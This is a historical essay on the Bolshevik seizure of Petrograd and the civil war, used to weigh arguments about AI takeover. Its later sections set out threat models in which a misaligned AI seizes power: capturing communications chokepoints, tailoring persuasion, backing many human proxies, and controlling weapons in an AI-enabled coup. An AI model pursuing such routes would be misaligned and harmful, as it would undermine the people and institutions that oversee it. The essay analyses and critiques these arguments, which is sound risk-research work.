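# The Bolshevik Seizure of Petrograd, the Russian Civil War and the Argument over AI Takeover

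## Russia in 1917 and why AI writers cite it

In the October Revolution of 1917 the Bolsheviks, a revolutionary socialist party under Vladimir Lenin, overthrew Russia's Provisional Government in Petrograd, then the capital and now St Petersburg. The operation took about two days, and few people died. The Bolsheviks then spent most of the next five years fighting for the rest of the former Russian Empire, in a civil war that killed millions. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI cite the quick seizure of Petrograd as evidence that a small, well-organised group can take over a state. Their critics reply that the Bolsheviks still had to fight a long war to control the rest of the country.

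Russia still used the Julian calendar in 1917, thirteen days behind the Gregorian calendar of western Europe, so 25 October in Petrograd was 7 November in London. The new government switched to the Gregorian calendar in February 1918. Historians usually use the Julian dates for 1917, and the dates below follow that convention.

### War, strikes and abdication

When Russia entered the First World War in 1914, Tsar Nicholas II ruled 163 million people with almost no constitutional limit on his power, according to the Digital History Reader's *Did the War Cause a Revolution?*, a university teaching text. Most of them lived by farming. The war went badly from 1915. Armies retreated, more than three million refugees moved east, and strikes multiplied. The Duma, Russia's parliament, had narrow powers and a franchise weighted towards property owners. In August 1915 most of its members called for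 a government that had the country's confidence. Nicholas refused, sacked most of his ministers and took personal command of the army. The historian Christopher Read (2014) judges in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)* that Russia was virtually a military dictatorship from then on.

On 23 February 1917 women marching in Petrograd for equal rights met textile workers protesting over bread. Two days later the city was close to a general strike. The authorities ordered the soldiers stationed in and around the city to march against the crowds. From 26 February the soldiers mutinied and joined the crowds with their weapons, according to Siobhan Peeling's *Dual Power* (2014).

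The tsar abdicated on 2 March, and historians disagree about why he gave up power so quickly. In 1905 the monarchy had held out for over a year against almost all of society, so a few days of unrest in one city seem insufficient to explain his fall. Some scholars therefore stress the role of the generals. Six of the seven front commanders telegraphed Nicholas to demand his abdication, believing Russia would fight better without him. They had no plan for what came next, and the monarchy lapsed when Nicholas's brother Mikhail declined the throne. Both explanations can be true, since the generals were dealing with a capital whose troops had stopped obeying.

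### Dual power

On 26 February the tsar had ordered the Duma to dissolve. Its leaders obeyed, but then met as private individuals in another room of their building, the Tauride Palace, and elected a committee to restore order. The Provisional Government, an unelected cabinet made up mostly of former Duma members, grew out of that committee. Peeling's *Provisional Government* explains that the cabinet was to run the country until an elected Constituent Assembly could take over.

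Socialists had convened the Petrograd Soviet of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies in the other wing of the palace. Soviets were elected councils that workers had first formed in the revolution of 1905, and in 1917 they sprang up again in much of the country. The Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries led the Petrograd Soviet at first. The Mensheviks were Marxists who believed Russia had to go through a long period of capitalism and democracy before socialism, while the Socialist Revolutionaries drew their support mainly from peasants. The Soviet's leaders refused to join the cabinet but set conditions for supporting it, including an amnesty, civil liberties, elections to the Constituent Assembly, the abolition of the police, and a promise not to disarm the mutinous regiments or send them to the front. The ministers had little choice but to accept. The deal did not cover the war or the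 distribution of land, on which the two sides could not agree.

Historians call this arrangement dual power. They usually describe the Provisional Government as responsible for running the country while the Soviet controlled what it needed to do so, such as the troops, the railways and the telegraph. Read rejects the term because the Soviet's leaders recognised the Provisional Government as the government and regarded themselves as a pressure group. This is a fair account of what the leaders wanted, but it does not settle whom the soldiers obeyed. The Soviet's power was also limited. Peeling reports the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's view that it could not command cohesive military forces or a working administration, and that its leaders feared the crowds would turn on them if they took office. Conditions varied in the provinces. In Nizhnii Novgorod and Kazan the two sides worked closely together,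 while Orlando Figes sees a breakdown of all central power, with local committees of every kind taking its place.

The best evidence about the soldiers is Order No. 1, which the Petrograd Soviet (1917) issued on 1 March. It required units to answer to the Soviet and their own elected committees in political matters, and to obey the Duma's Military Commission except where its orders conflicted with the Soviet's. The committees were to control the rifles, machine-guns and armoured cars and never issue them to officers, "not even at their insistence". On duty the men still owed strict discipline. An officer could therefore drill his company but could not arm it against the committee's wishes, and a minister who wanted troops for a political quarrel needed the Soviet's consent. The garrison had already mutinied before the order was issued. Peeling judges that the order immediately damaged the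 government's influence over the army and further weakened discipline in the regiments.

### The July Days and the Kornilov affair

The Provisional Government intended to continue the war. In the spring, after an outcry over a minister's commitment to the tsar's territorial aims, moderate socialists from the Soviet joined the cabinet to shore it up, and came to share the blame for its failures. Alexander Kerensky, a socialist lawyer who had belonged to both the government and the Soviet from the start, became minister of war. In June the army attacked in Galicia, in the belief that this would restore discipline and morale. The soldiers' committees were willing to defend Russia but not to attack, and the offensive was a disaster.

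The government and the high command then tried to move radical units out of Petrograd, against the agreement made in March. The units resisted, and from 3 to 7 July, known as the July Days, the government was at the mercy of armed sailors from the Kronstadt naval base and their soldier and worker allies. The rising failed because nobody would lead it to a conclusion, which Read attributes to the caution of all the left-wing parties, including the Bolsheviks. V. I. Shishkin (2016), in *Russian Social Democratic Labour Party (Bolshevik) as a Means of Social Mobility*, is more critical of the Bolsheviks, who he thinks were testing the government by force and came close to catastrophe. The government shut down the Bolshevik press and accused the party of undermining the offensive on German instructions, a charge Read calls spurious. Lenin fled to Finland. Leon Trotsky, who joined the party that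 summer, gave himself up.

Kerensky, now prime minister, had the initiative for about two months. The new commander-in-chief, General Lavr Kornilov, wanted to suppress the soldiers' committees and put the railways and major factories under martial law. In late August he moved troops towards Petrograd, ostensibly to deal with the Soviet. An informer told Kerensky that Kornilov meant to make himself head of the government. Kornilov then appeared to confirm this, in an exchange where nobody spelled out what he was confirming. The details are still unclear. Kerensky ordered Kornilov's arrest and made a deal with the Soviet, under which he armed its supporters and released political prisoners, including Trotsky. A delegation persuaded the advancing soldiers to stop.

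The Bolsheviks, whom the government had tried to disarm in July, now had weapons and could present themselves as defenders of the revolution. Kerensky had almost no support after the Kornilov affair. The officers thought he had betrayed Kornilov, and the left remembered that he had worked with Kornilov first.

### How the Bolsheviks grew

The Bolsheviks began in 1903 as a faction of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party, a Marxist party that also included the Mensheviks. Until 1917 they worked mostly underground, with a core of professional revolutionaries and the stated aim of taking state power. Lenin returned from exile in April 1917 and told them not to support the Provisional Government. This kept them out of the coalitions, so they could attack every cabinet that failed on peace, land and living standards. They also adopted the popular slogans of peace, bread, land and all power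 to the soviets, even where these conflicted with their own doctrine. For example, they accepted that peasants should seize land, though their policy was for the state to own it.

Membership figures are unreliable. In the first weeks after the February Revolution, local branches often enrolled people by list, against party rules, and even in Petrograd many branches had no one to keep records. Shishkin compares the rival estimates.

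| Moment in 1917 | Lowest estimate | Standard Soviet figure | Shishkin's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the February Revolution | 10,000 | 23,600 | at most 15,200 |
| Late April | 40,000 | about 80,000 | about 70,000 |
| Sixth Party Congress, late July | 177,000 | 240,000 | about 177,000 |
| End of October | | | 350,000 |

The standard figures are too high, for reasons that can be traced. The statistician S. G. Strumilin arrived at 23,600 for February by working back from a 1922 party census, relying on members' own statements of when they had joined. The April total counts everyone in local organisations that Bolsheviks still shared with other Social Democrats. The 240,000 counts the party's 26,000 members in military organisations twice. The party still grew nearly fifteenfold in eight months from the standard February figure, and 23-fold from Shishkin's. By the end of that period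 its members were only about one in 470 of the prewar population.

Votes followed the same course, but later. At the first All-Russian Congress of Soviets, in June, 105 of the 1,090 delegates were Bolsheviks. In Petrograd's municipal elections on 20 August the party took a third of the vote. On 31 August, just after Kornilov's defeat, the Petrograd Soviet backed a key Bolshevik proposal for the first time, and the Moscow Soviet followed on 5 September. On 25 September Trotsky became chairman of the Petrograd Soviet. Much of the new support came from people who had earlier backed the Mensheviks. Read estimates that at the time of the Kornilov affair the Bolsheviks were still hardly known across 90 per cent of the country. Their support was concentrated in the big cities and the army units of the north-west, and so included the capital and the troops nearest to it.

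### Chronology, 1917 to 1922

- 23 February to 2 March 1917: strikes and mutiny in Petrograd; the tsar abdicates; the Provisional Government and the Petrograd Soviet form.
- 3 to 7 July: the July Days.
- Late August: the Kornilov affair.
- 24 to 26 October: Bolshevik-led forces take Petrograd and arrest the ministers; a congress of soviets approves a government under Lenin.
- 7 December: the new government founds the Cheka, its political police.
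- 6 January 1918 (19 January in the new calendar): the Bolsheviks close the elected Constituent Assembly after a single sitting.
- 3 March 1918: Russia leaves the world war by the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk.
- 1918 to 1920: the main civil war between the Reds, the Bolshevik side, and the Whites, the anti-Bolshevik armies led mainly by former tsarist officers. Peasant bands known as Greens fight both.
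- March 1921: the Red Army crushes a revolt at Kronstadt; the party gives up grain requisitioning, the compulsory taking of peasants' grain.
- October 1922: Red forces enter Vladivostok, on the Pacific.
- 30 December 1922: the Soviet Union comes into being.

### Seizing, holding and the argument about AI

Seizing power means taking the buildings, communications and people through which a government gives orders. In October 1917, for example, the Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC), the Petrograd Soviet body that directed the rising, sent its forces into the telegraph office, the telephone exchange, the railway stations and the State Bank, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia's *October Revolution (October Armed Revolt) of 1917*. Holding power means getting orders obeyed across a territory, over time and against resistance. The Bolsheviks had achieved this across most of the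 former empire by the end of 1922.

A group can seize power and then fail to hold it. In the podcast interview *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, gave Dwarkesh Patel two examples: the Paris Commune of 1871, which was confined to Paris, and the socialist republic that revolutionaries declared in Bavaria after the First World War. Armies put both down within months. Kotkin attributes this to the armies being full of peasants with a stake in the existing order, whereas Russia's peasant soldiers were seizing land themselves.

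A coup d'état is a sudden illegal seizure of government by a small group, usually from inside the state. Kornilov's march on Petrograd was an attempted coup, if Kerensky was right about the general's intentions. An insurrection is an armed rising against a government, with support from outside the state. The February rising was an insurrection in which soldiers joined the strikers. The October seizure of power is harder to classify. Until the early 1920s, Bolshevik authors called it the October *perevorot*, which literally means "overturning", though translators render it as "coup". Soviet historians later settled on "armed uprising".

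In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over human affairs against the will of the people concerned. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* that a superintelligent AI able to act on its own will probably exist soon, that some instance of it will attempt a takeover, that the attempt will probably succeed, and that its success will be permanent. One objection is that such an AI would start with no army and few human helpers. Cases in which a handful of people took over a state weaken that objection, particularly if, as Carl Shulman suggested on Patel's podcast, the AI could be at least as skilled as effective human politicians. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued from the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors, while warning that such cases prove nothing about AI. James Miller's essay *Precedents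 for the Unprecedented* cites the Bolsheviks directly. A related worry is the AI-enabled coup, in which a few people use AI in place of the human supporters a coup has needed. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. All these precedents are most relevant to seizing power. PauseAI's claim of permanence is about keeping it, which took the Bolsheviks years of war. Should arguments about AI takeover draw on the easy seizure, on the long war to keep power, or on neither?

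## The view that October shows how few people a seizure needs

The idea that a small, disciplined group can take a state by capturing a few places at the right moment long predates worries about AI. Lenin sketched something like it about two weeks before the seizure of Petrograd, and by 1931 an Italian author had turned it into a general theory of coups.

### Lenin's list of places

On 8 October 1917 Lenin, still in hiding, wrote a short letter to the Bolsheviks in Petrograd, *Advice of an Onlooker*, which the party newspaper *Pravda* first printed three years later (Lenin 1920). He warned that giving power to the soviets now "means armed uprising", which he thought some of his comrades had not considered. He listed five rules for an uprising and credited them to Marx, though Friedrich Engels had written the passage. Insurgents must never begin unless they mean to go all the way. They must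 bring far greater force than the enemy to the decisive point, keep attacking, strike by surprise while the enemy's forces are scattered, and win some success every day, or every hour if the fighting is in one city.

For Petrograd this meant the fleet, the workers and the army units should occupy the telephone exchange, the telegraph office, the railway stations "and above all, the bridges", and hold them at any cost. Small detachments of the most determined young workers and sailors would take the important points and surround the officers' schools. Lenin expected two or three days of fighting to decide everything.

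The list makes sense given how a government uses its troops. Orders reach the barracks by telephone and telegraph, reinforcements come by rail, and in Petrograd, a city of rivers and canals, soldiers have to cross bridges. A small detachment at the telephone exchange can therefore keep far more soldiers out of action than it could fight, provided those soldiers are waiting for orders.

The letter gives less support to the idea that a few people are enough. Lenin wanted "a gigantic superiority of forces" over the government's defenders, whom he put at 15,000 to 20,000 or perhaps more. He wanted the entire navy, and attacks from Finland, Kronstadt and Revel (now Tallinn) as well as from the working-class districts. The small detachments were to go first, as part of a very large force. He also took for granted that the workers and peasants were on the Bolsheviks' side. Supporters of the view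 can answer that Lenin overestimated the resistance and that the rising needed fewer people than he asked for. That may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the rising itself rather than from the letter.

### Malaparte's theory and Trotsky's reply

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that a seizure of power needs neither a large force nor popular support. His book *Coup d'Etat* came out in French in 1931 and in Sylvia Saunders's English translation the next year. It compares eight figures, including Napoleon, Mussolini and Hitler, who was not yet in power, and presents much of its argument as dialogue. In the chapter on Russia, Lenin and Trotsky debate whether a coup depends on historical conditions.

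Malaparte credited Trotsky with October's success. In his account, Trotsky won with a small trained force that seized the capital's technical services, such as its communications and railways. Malaparte thought Lenin's strategy depended on the state of Russia in 1917, but that Trotsky's tactics would work elsewhere. In the book, Trotsky tells Lenin that the strategy requires too many favourable circumstances, whereas "the insurrection needs nothing, it is self-sufficing". Malaparte claimed the coup would have been "just as successful" if Raymond Poincaré, the French president during the war, had been in Kerensky's place. He therefore considered Trotsky's tactics a permanent danger to the governments of Europe, and Lenin's strategy no immediate danger.

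If Malaparte were right that the technique of seizing power works under all conditions, any sufficiently competent actor could use it, which would have serious consequences for AI.

Trotsky, by then in exile, answered in a November 1932 speech to social democratic students in Copenhagen, *In Defence Of October* (Trotsky, 1932). He called the dialogues an invention from beginning to end, and asked what purpose Lenin's strategy had served if tactics alone could do the job anywhere, and why revolutions seldom succeed if all they need is "a few technical recipes". This is a good objection, because anyone could study the methods of October after 1917, and if they worked everywhere there should have been many more Octobers. Malaparte could reply that governments had studied them too, and his book does cover both how to carry out a coup and how to defend against one. But then the result depends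 on who is defending, and the claim about Poincaré fails.

Trotsky compared the party to an obstetrician who performs a Caesarean. The party could deliver the revolution but could not have produced one "if Russia had not carried it within its body". His main evidence was the countryside, where by the autumn of 1917 peasants were in revolt in 482 districts, about three-quarters of the total.

Trotsky made the point more precisely in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, where a chapter on the art of insurrection discusses Auguste Blanqui, a nineteenth-century French revolutionary who had seen many risings fail. Blanqui concluded that insurgents needed organised detachments, a central command, proper equipment and well-placed barricades. Trotsky accepted these rules as military realism, but thought Blanqui was wrong to reason that because insurgents who break them lose, insurgents who keep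 them will win. The Bolsheviks captured the telephone exchange and won, but that likewise does not show that capturing an exchange is enough to win.

On Trotsky's account, a small force was enough in October because the Bolsheviks had already done most of the work by winning over the Petrograd garrison. The first task of any insurrection, he argued, is to bring the troops over, and insurgents usually have to do this in the streets, by strikes, marches and fighting. He thought no earlier insurgents had won over the troops so completely before the rising began. The Bolsheviks then had only to defeat a minority of officers, officer cadets, shock battalions and perhaps Cossacks, a task he called "purely military in character".

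Trotsky had reasons to tell the story this way, since he had led the Petrograd Soviet and a rising with popular support was easier to justify than a seizure by a few. But he was also rejecting a theory that gave him personal credit for the victory, and his account of the garrison agrees with an opponent's. Boris Sokolov, who directed the Socialist Revolutionaries' military work, wrote that the soldiers were drifting towards the Bolsheviks but had no wish to fight for them. He added that "one or two regiments wholly loyal and capable of fighting" could have kept the whole garrison obedient. So the government could also have won with a small force if it had found one.

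Some of Trotsky's account supports the view. He insisted that a mass movement cannot take power without a plan and a conspiracy. In February the crowds had no party leading them, so power passed to politicians who had tried to hold the movement back. He concluded that the party had always been the weakest link in revolutions that failed elsewhere. If he was right, social crises are fairly common, but organisations able to use them are rare. That is a better reason to worry about AI than Malaparte's theory, because an AI might supply the organisation.

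### What writers on AI take from the case

James Miller's essay of January 2026 includes the Bolsheviks in a catalogue of takeovers. He argues that October shows how a fairly small, disciplined faction can push aside a broader but divided elite once it controls the key points of coordination and communication. The Bolsheviks used the Military Revolutionary Committee as a command centre, quietly took over telephone exchanges, bridges, stations and government buildings, and presented the seizure in their propaganda as the inevitable will of the workers. Their rivals could not organise a response before the takeover was complete. Miller thinks a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, would be in a similar position if it gained influence over communications, logistics and decision-making. It would also have "a far greater edge in persuasion". It could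 tailor propaganda to each person's psychology, exploit divisions between institutions and bypass officials who could block it.

Miller gives the captured buildings and the propaganda about equal weight. If Trotsky's account of the garrison is correct, the propaganda mattered more, because it had won the regiments away from the government before anyone occupied a telephone exchange. This helps Miller's case in one way, since he expects an AI to be strongest at persuasion, but it also makes the process look slower. The Bolsheviks spent most of eight months openly winning over Petrograd's soldiers and workers, while the government tried to stop them.

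*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that began as an argument with a friend, describes a different route to power. The friend thought that power works like an efficient market. People notice new tricks and adapt to them, so society, unlike a computer, does not go from safe to hacked in a moment. The writer replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had each taken over a country quickly. An AI could pick a human proxy, or more realistically several, help them take over a country, and put more effort into those who made progress. The writer does not expect this to happen, because an AI would probably have faster methods, but uses the example to show that a takeover is possible without them.

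The essay answers the objection that such men were merely lucky. Lenin failed for years until the war gave him his chance, but an AI could also fail for years and wait for a chance. Lenin and Hitler were unusually open about wanting power and wrote down their plans long before carrying them out. Such ambition is rare in the population but much less rare among dictators, which suggests that it helps people take power.

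It probably does help, though that leaves open how often it is enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in ten million becomes a dictator, that one in ten thousand has this sort of ambition, and that nine dictators in ten have it. An ambitious person is then 9,000 times likelier than the average adult to become a dictator, but still has less than one chance in a thousand. An AI that backed a thousand such people would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success, even if its help added nothing. This calculation assumes, however, that the proxies' fates are independent. Proxies in the same country would be competing for the same office and waiting for the same crisis, and the police might find several of them by catching one. Society would also adapt, as the friend argued, because each failure would teach the authorities something.

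Whether an AI would have to wait for a crisis is also in dispute. According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, much of Leninism is advice on how to push a stable society into instability. Trotsky, by contrast, held that leaders cannot call up an insurrection at will, and that their job is to recognise the moment for one, which may last a few weeks or at most a few months. Lenin's letter of 8 October fits Trotsky's description better, since it is about how to act when support already exists. An AI might still be better than people at spotting such a moment, and it could prepare for longer.

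Readers of the essay also questioned its assumption about persuasion. One pointed out that humans evolved to persuade each other but not to do mathematics, so superhuman persuasion might come well after superhuman mathematics. The same reader then doubted this, since language models already persuade fairly well in writing. Another observed that cult leaders rely on much more than words, including drugs and social pressure. These doubts only partly weaken the essay's reasoning about proxies, because a charismatic human proxy could supply some of what the AI lacked.

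The argument in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, does not depend on persuading a population. The report refers to a few battalions, at most a few thousand soldiers, when it discusses someone using AI to design new autonomous weapons or hack the army's existing ones. It concludes that controlling a fraction of a country's forces might be enough if the plotters can keep the rest from intervening. This condition is close to what Trotsky said about the garrison. Most of Petrograd's soldiers stayed out of the fighting, so the few who took part could decide it. The report is mainly about people who use AI to take power, but it adds that a coup with the help of secretly misaligned systems might succeed for a time, until those systems took power for themselves.

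### The argument step by step

None of these authors sets out the whole argument from October to AI. Put together, their claims come to something like this:

1. (Historical) Few people took an active part in capturing Petrograd, compared with the garrison and the population of the city.
2. (Historical) They won because they were better organised than their opponents and captured the places through which the government gave orders.
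3. (Historical) Taking the capital put them in a position to rule Russia.
4. (About AI) An advanced AI could plan, coordinate and persuade at least as well as the Bolsheviks.
5. (About AI) Modern states also depend on a limited number of such places and systems, and an AI could reach them over computer networks or through people acting for it.
6. (About AI) The things the Bolsheviks had and an AI would lack, such as a party with members in the factories and regiments, would not make the decisive difference.

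The conclusion is that an AI with few human supporters could take over a state.

Trotsky's reply to Malaparte attacks the claim that organisation and captured buildings explain the victory. The claim is more accurate if it adds that most of the armed men in the city would not fight for the government. The argument from October to AI takeover then needs a matching claim, that an AI would either find the armed forces in a similar mood or be able to keep them from acting. Forethought suggests it could do this by controlling enough of the weapons directly, and Miller suggests persuasion. Neither follows from the Russian case, where soldiers had been in mutiny since February and wanted to go home.

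The claim about the party is the least discussed of the six. Bolsheviks worked in the factories and served in the regiments, where ordinary soldiers could see and question them. According to Trotsky, the workers' influence broke the garrison away from the government. An AI would need human allies who could do the same, or would have to win soldiers' trust without them.

### October as a success among many attempts

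People remember October because it succeeded. Failed takeovers seldom make a list of famous ones, so the list would look much the same whether half of all attempts succeeded or only one in a thousand did. Miller's catalogue is open to this criticism because it consists almost entirely of successful takeovers.

The usual defence is that October is an existence proof. If the group that took Petrograd really was small, October refutes the claim that a small group can never take the capital of a great power. But we cannot tell from one case how often such attempts succeed, because we would also need to count the failures. We also cannot tell what caused the success, since organisation, the war and the mood of the garrison were all present at once. Applying the case to an AI requires a further argument that the AI resembles the Bolsheviks in whatever respect mattered.

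In his essay on three conquerors, Kokotajlo addressed the objection that he had selected rare successes. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had by 1513 carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo replies that all three came from the same small region at about the same time and attacked three separate empires. Dozens of less successful conquerors followed them. He also denies that there were many failures to set against these successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no second region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese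 could have failed.

He says he had never heard of Afonso before the day he began writing. He already had Cortés and Pizarro as examples, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and found one when he looked. This is better than hand-picking all three cases, but it is a weak test because he was looking for successes, and a similar search for failures might have found some.

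The cluster does support Kokotajlo's conclusion that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. His readers mainly disputed the cause. One argued that smallpox and other diseases from Europe had already wrecked the American empires, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. In response, Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the limit and said that his original claims were correct.

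Afonso is the important case here, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted only to take and hold ports, he had more support from home than the other two, and his takeover was the least complete. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, but also between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. His case resembles October in that a small core did the organising while a much larger body of people either fought beside it or declined to defend the old rulers.

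October does not belong to a cluster like the one Kokotajlo describes. Trotsky wrote that the conditions for a lasting workers' revolution had come together only once, and he listed nine other revolutions and crises, from the Paris Commune to Spain in 1931, that had gone differently. That is one success in ten, but he made the list to show how hard it is to build a good party. Counting coups would give a different rate. Malaparte's eight figures include Mussolini, Miguel Primo de Rivera in Spain and Józef Piłsudski in Poland, who all took power, and Wolfgang Kapp, whose putsch in Berlin in 1920 collapsed within days. The success rate therefore depends on whether October counts as a workers' revolution or a coup in a weak state, and it is unclear from the record which one an AI's attempt would be more like.

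Kokotajlo's modest conclusion is enough to answer someone who thinks a small force cannot take over. PauseAI's claim that an AI's attempt would probably succeed needs more support. A low success rate would still be worrying if an AI could try many times, as the essay on proxies supposes, or if the first success were permanent. The Bolsheviks got a second chance after the July Days because Kerensky quarrelled with Kornilov.

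## The view that the civil war shows the real price of power

People who take the opposite view accept that a small force captured Petrograd. They do not think its size is a good guide to how hard it is to take over a country, because capturing the capital was easy compared with winning the civil war. Lenin said something similar four months after the rising.

### Lenin on beginning and continuing a revolution

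On 7 March 1918 Lenin had to persuade the party's Seventh Congress to accept the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which his government had signed four days earlier. Germany had dictated the terms, and a left-wing group of Bolsheviks wanted to go on fighting. Lenin (1918) told them in *Political Report Of The Central Committee* that they had misread their own success. He said that starting a revolution in the country of Nicholas and Rasputin had been "as easy as lifting a feather". It had been "immeasurably more easy for us to start" one than it would be in western Europe, but Russians would find it harder to continue.

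He thought the Bolsheviks had already won the civil war, so he did not mean that it was the hard part. He said that most of the population had taken their side, and that troops sent against them had changed sides or wavered near Petrograd, in Moscow, in Orenburg and in Ukraine. He expected the two remaining tasks to be far harder. One was organisation, which meant keeping accounts, controlling large enterprises and running the whole economy to a single plan. The other was surviving the foreign powers, which he thought had left the revolution alone only because they were busy fighting each other.

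The main war against the Whites was still to come, so Lenin could not yet know its toll. His mistake is better evidence for the view than his remark about the feather, because he had held the capital for four months and still did not see that most of the fighting lay ahead.

Lenin thought a revolution would be harder to start in western Europe, where capitalism had given everyone "democratic culture and organisation", but easier to continue. If he was right, a modern state would be harder to seize than Russia was, which counts against Malaparte's claim that Trotsky's tactics would work anywhere. It might also be easier to hold, because the new rulers would inherit institutions that worked. Russia's civil war would then overstate how much it would take to hold power in such a state.

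Lenin repeated the point on 15 April 1919, while White armies were in the field. He wrote in *The Third International and Its Place in History* (Lenin, 1919) that it had been "easier for the Russians" to begin but would be harder for them to reach final victory, by which he meant "the complete organisation of a socialist society". The difficulty he had in mind was therefore mainly that of building socialism. His six reasons for the easy start included the backwardness of the tsarist monarchy, the peasants' simultaneous revolt against the landowners and the experience people had gained in 1905. He also listed Russia's geography, which let it "hold out longer" against stronger armies, although that explains why the Bolsheviks could keep power rather than why it was easy to begin.

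### Why Petrograd was not enough in July

The July Days are better evidence, because the Bolsheviks had a chance to take the capital then and passed it up. Trotsky estimated that at least half a million people joined the demonstration on its second day. They walked past the main government buildings, and he thought the Red Guards of one factory, the Putilov works, could have occupied those buildings. He concluded that the party could easily have taken power, but that "It is not enough to seize the power – you have to hold it."

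He thought the garrison would not have defended a Bolshevik government. By the evening of 4 July some undecided units were leaning towards the Soviet's moderate leaders. The next day the undecided regiments sided with them, and regiments that favoured the Bolsheviks tried to look neutral. The government picked reliable troops near the capital to send against the city, and neither the other soldiers nor the railway workers stopped them. The provinces lagged further behind. In Moscow the Bolshevik committee voted down a proposal to occupy the post office and the telegraph and telephone stations, because it did not think the city was ready. A party member in Samara, on the Volga, recalled that "we were a mere handful".

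Lenin had reached the same judgement before the October rising. In *Marxism and Insurrection* (Lenin, 1921), a letter of September 1917 to the party's Central Committee, he wrote that the party could not have kept power in July "either physically or politically", because its workers and soldiers would not have fought and died for Petrograd, and the army and the provinces would have marched against the city. By September, he argued, the party had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, unrest had spread across the country, and the moderate socialists were wavering.

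Both men had an interest in this judgement, since Trotsky was defending the party's decision not to rise in July and Lenin was trying to convince his colleagues that September was different. Trotsky's survey of the provinces also shows only how they reacted to a demonstration that failed, and they might have reacted differently to a new government. In the textile town of Ivanovo-Voznesensk, where Bolsheviks already led the soviet, the soviet decided to take control of the telephone and telegraph after hearing a rumour that the Provisional Government had fallen. Forty thousand people demonstrated, many of them armed. The soviet backed down when it learned that the rumour was false.

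Even so, July and October are useful to compare because the city and the party were largely the same. If Lenin and Trotsky were right, a small force could have taken Petrograd in either month but kept it only in October, so the size of the force cannot explain the difference.

Trotsky also pointed out how little of the country the October rising covered. He had written that the rising was three-quarters, if not nine-tenths, complete before 25 October, because the party had by then won over the garrison. Lev Kamenev, a leading Bolshevik who had opposed the rising, ridiculed this, asking why the Central Committee had still been debating whether to rise at all. Trotsky answered, among other things, that the Military Revolutionary Committee operated only in Petrograd and that the rest of the country also had to be considered. The Central Committee therefore had good reason to weigh its chances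 even on 26 October, after the victory in the capital.

### The argument from obedience

The view rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Controlling a country means getting orders obeyed across its territory.
2. Capturing the capital gives a group the means of issuing orders, but does not make people obey them.
3. The Bolsheviks had to win or force obedience across Russia, and this took very large numbers of people, including an army of several million.
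4. The number of people who captured Petrograd is therefore a poor measure of what it took to control Russia.

The Provisional Government is good evidence that holding a capital does not make people obey. It controlled the ministries, but according to *Lenin and the Russian Revolution* (Hill, 1971), the army and the working class obeyed the Petrograd Soviet's orders more than the government's.

The Bolsheviks soon had the same trouble. When the German army advanced in February 1918, Lenin told the congress, Russian troops fled in panic all the way to Gatchina, just south of Petrograd, and only the best sailors and the Putilov workers stood firm. The soldiers abandoned positions that the Germans had never reached. A telegraph operator "recaptured" one station by wiring that there were no Germans in sight. Lenin's government controlled the telegraph and railway offices but still expected to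 lose Petrograd within days. The soldiers' refusal to fight had helped the Bolsheviks take the city from Kerensky, and they now nearly lost it for the same reason.

Support for the party also did not guarantee obedience to it. Trotsky divided the people the Bolsheviks could count on into three groups. The first, mainly industrial workers, would follow the party itself. The second, which included most of the soldiers, would follow it as long as it acted through the soviets. The third, made up of more conservative workers and soldiers and many peasants, would follow the soviets in spite of their Bolshevik leaders. The Moscow garrison had voted 90 per cent Bolshevik in September, yet delegates at a party conference in October were unsure that the troops would come out if the party called them, though they thought all of them might if the Soviet did.

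The premise about large numbers needs a qualification. Lenin recalled that in the weeks after October the Bolsheviks could enter any town they liked, proclaim soviet power and win over nine-tenths of the workers within days. If he was right, obedience was easy to get in many towns at first, and it became harder to get when armed enemies contested it and when the government needed things from the peasants, who were most of the population. This does little harm to the argument, because the argument is about holding power. But the millions came later, and a defender of the opposite view will ask what made it possible to raise them.

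### Who applies the argument to AI

Few published writers have used the civil war to argue that an AI takeover would be hard. The argument appears mainly in online discussion. One exchange was about whether people could still make a revolution once artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) arrives. One participant described October as a strike at the top of the government that let the Bolsheviks take over the existing state. Another replied that it was a coup that led to several years of civil war, and that later Soviet historians were mostly responsible for its reputation as an obvious turning point.

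This is a fair correction of the history, but the second commenter was not arguing that an AI would struggle to take over. Both participants thought that revolutions of this kind would fail in a world with advanced AI. If so, advanced AI would protect whoever already held power, making it harder for a rogue AI to overthrow a government with its own advanced AI, and harder for people to remove an AI that had taken over.

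The friend quoted in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comes closer to the argument when he says "Society resists, pushes back". He does not seem to have mentioned the civil war, but it is a good example, since former tsarist officers, peasant bands and foreign governments all turned against the Bolsheviks after the seizure. They pushed back too late, though. The Bolsheviks had months to establish themselves before the main war began, and they won it.

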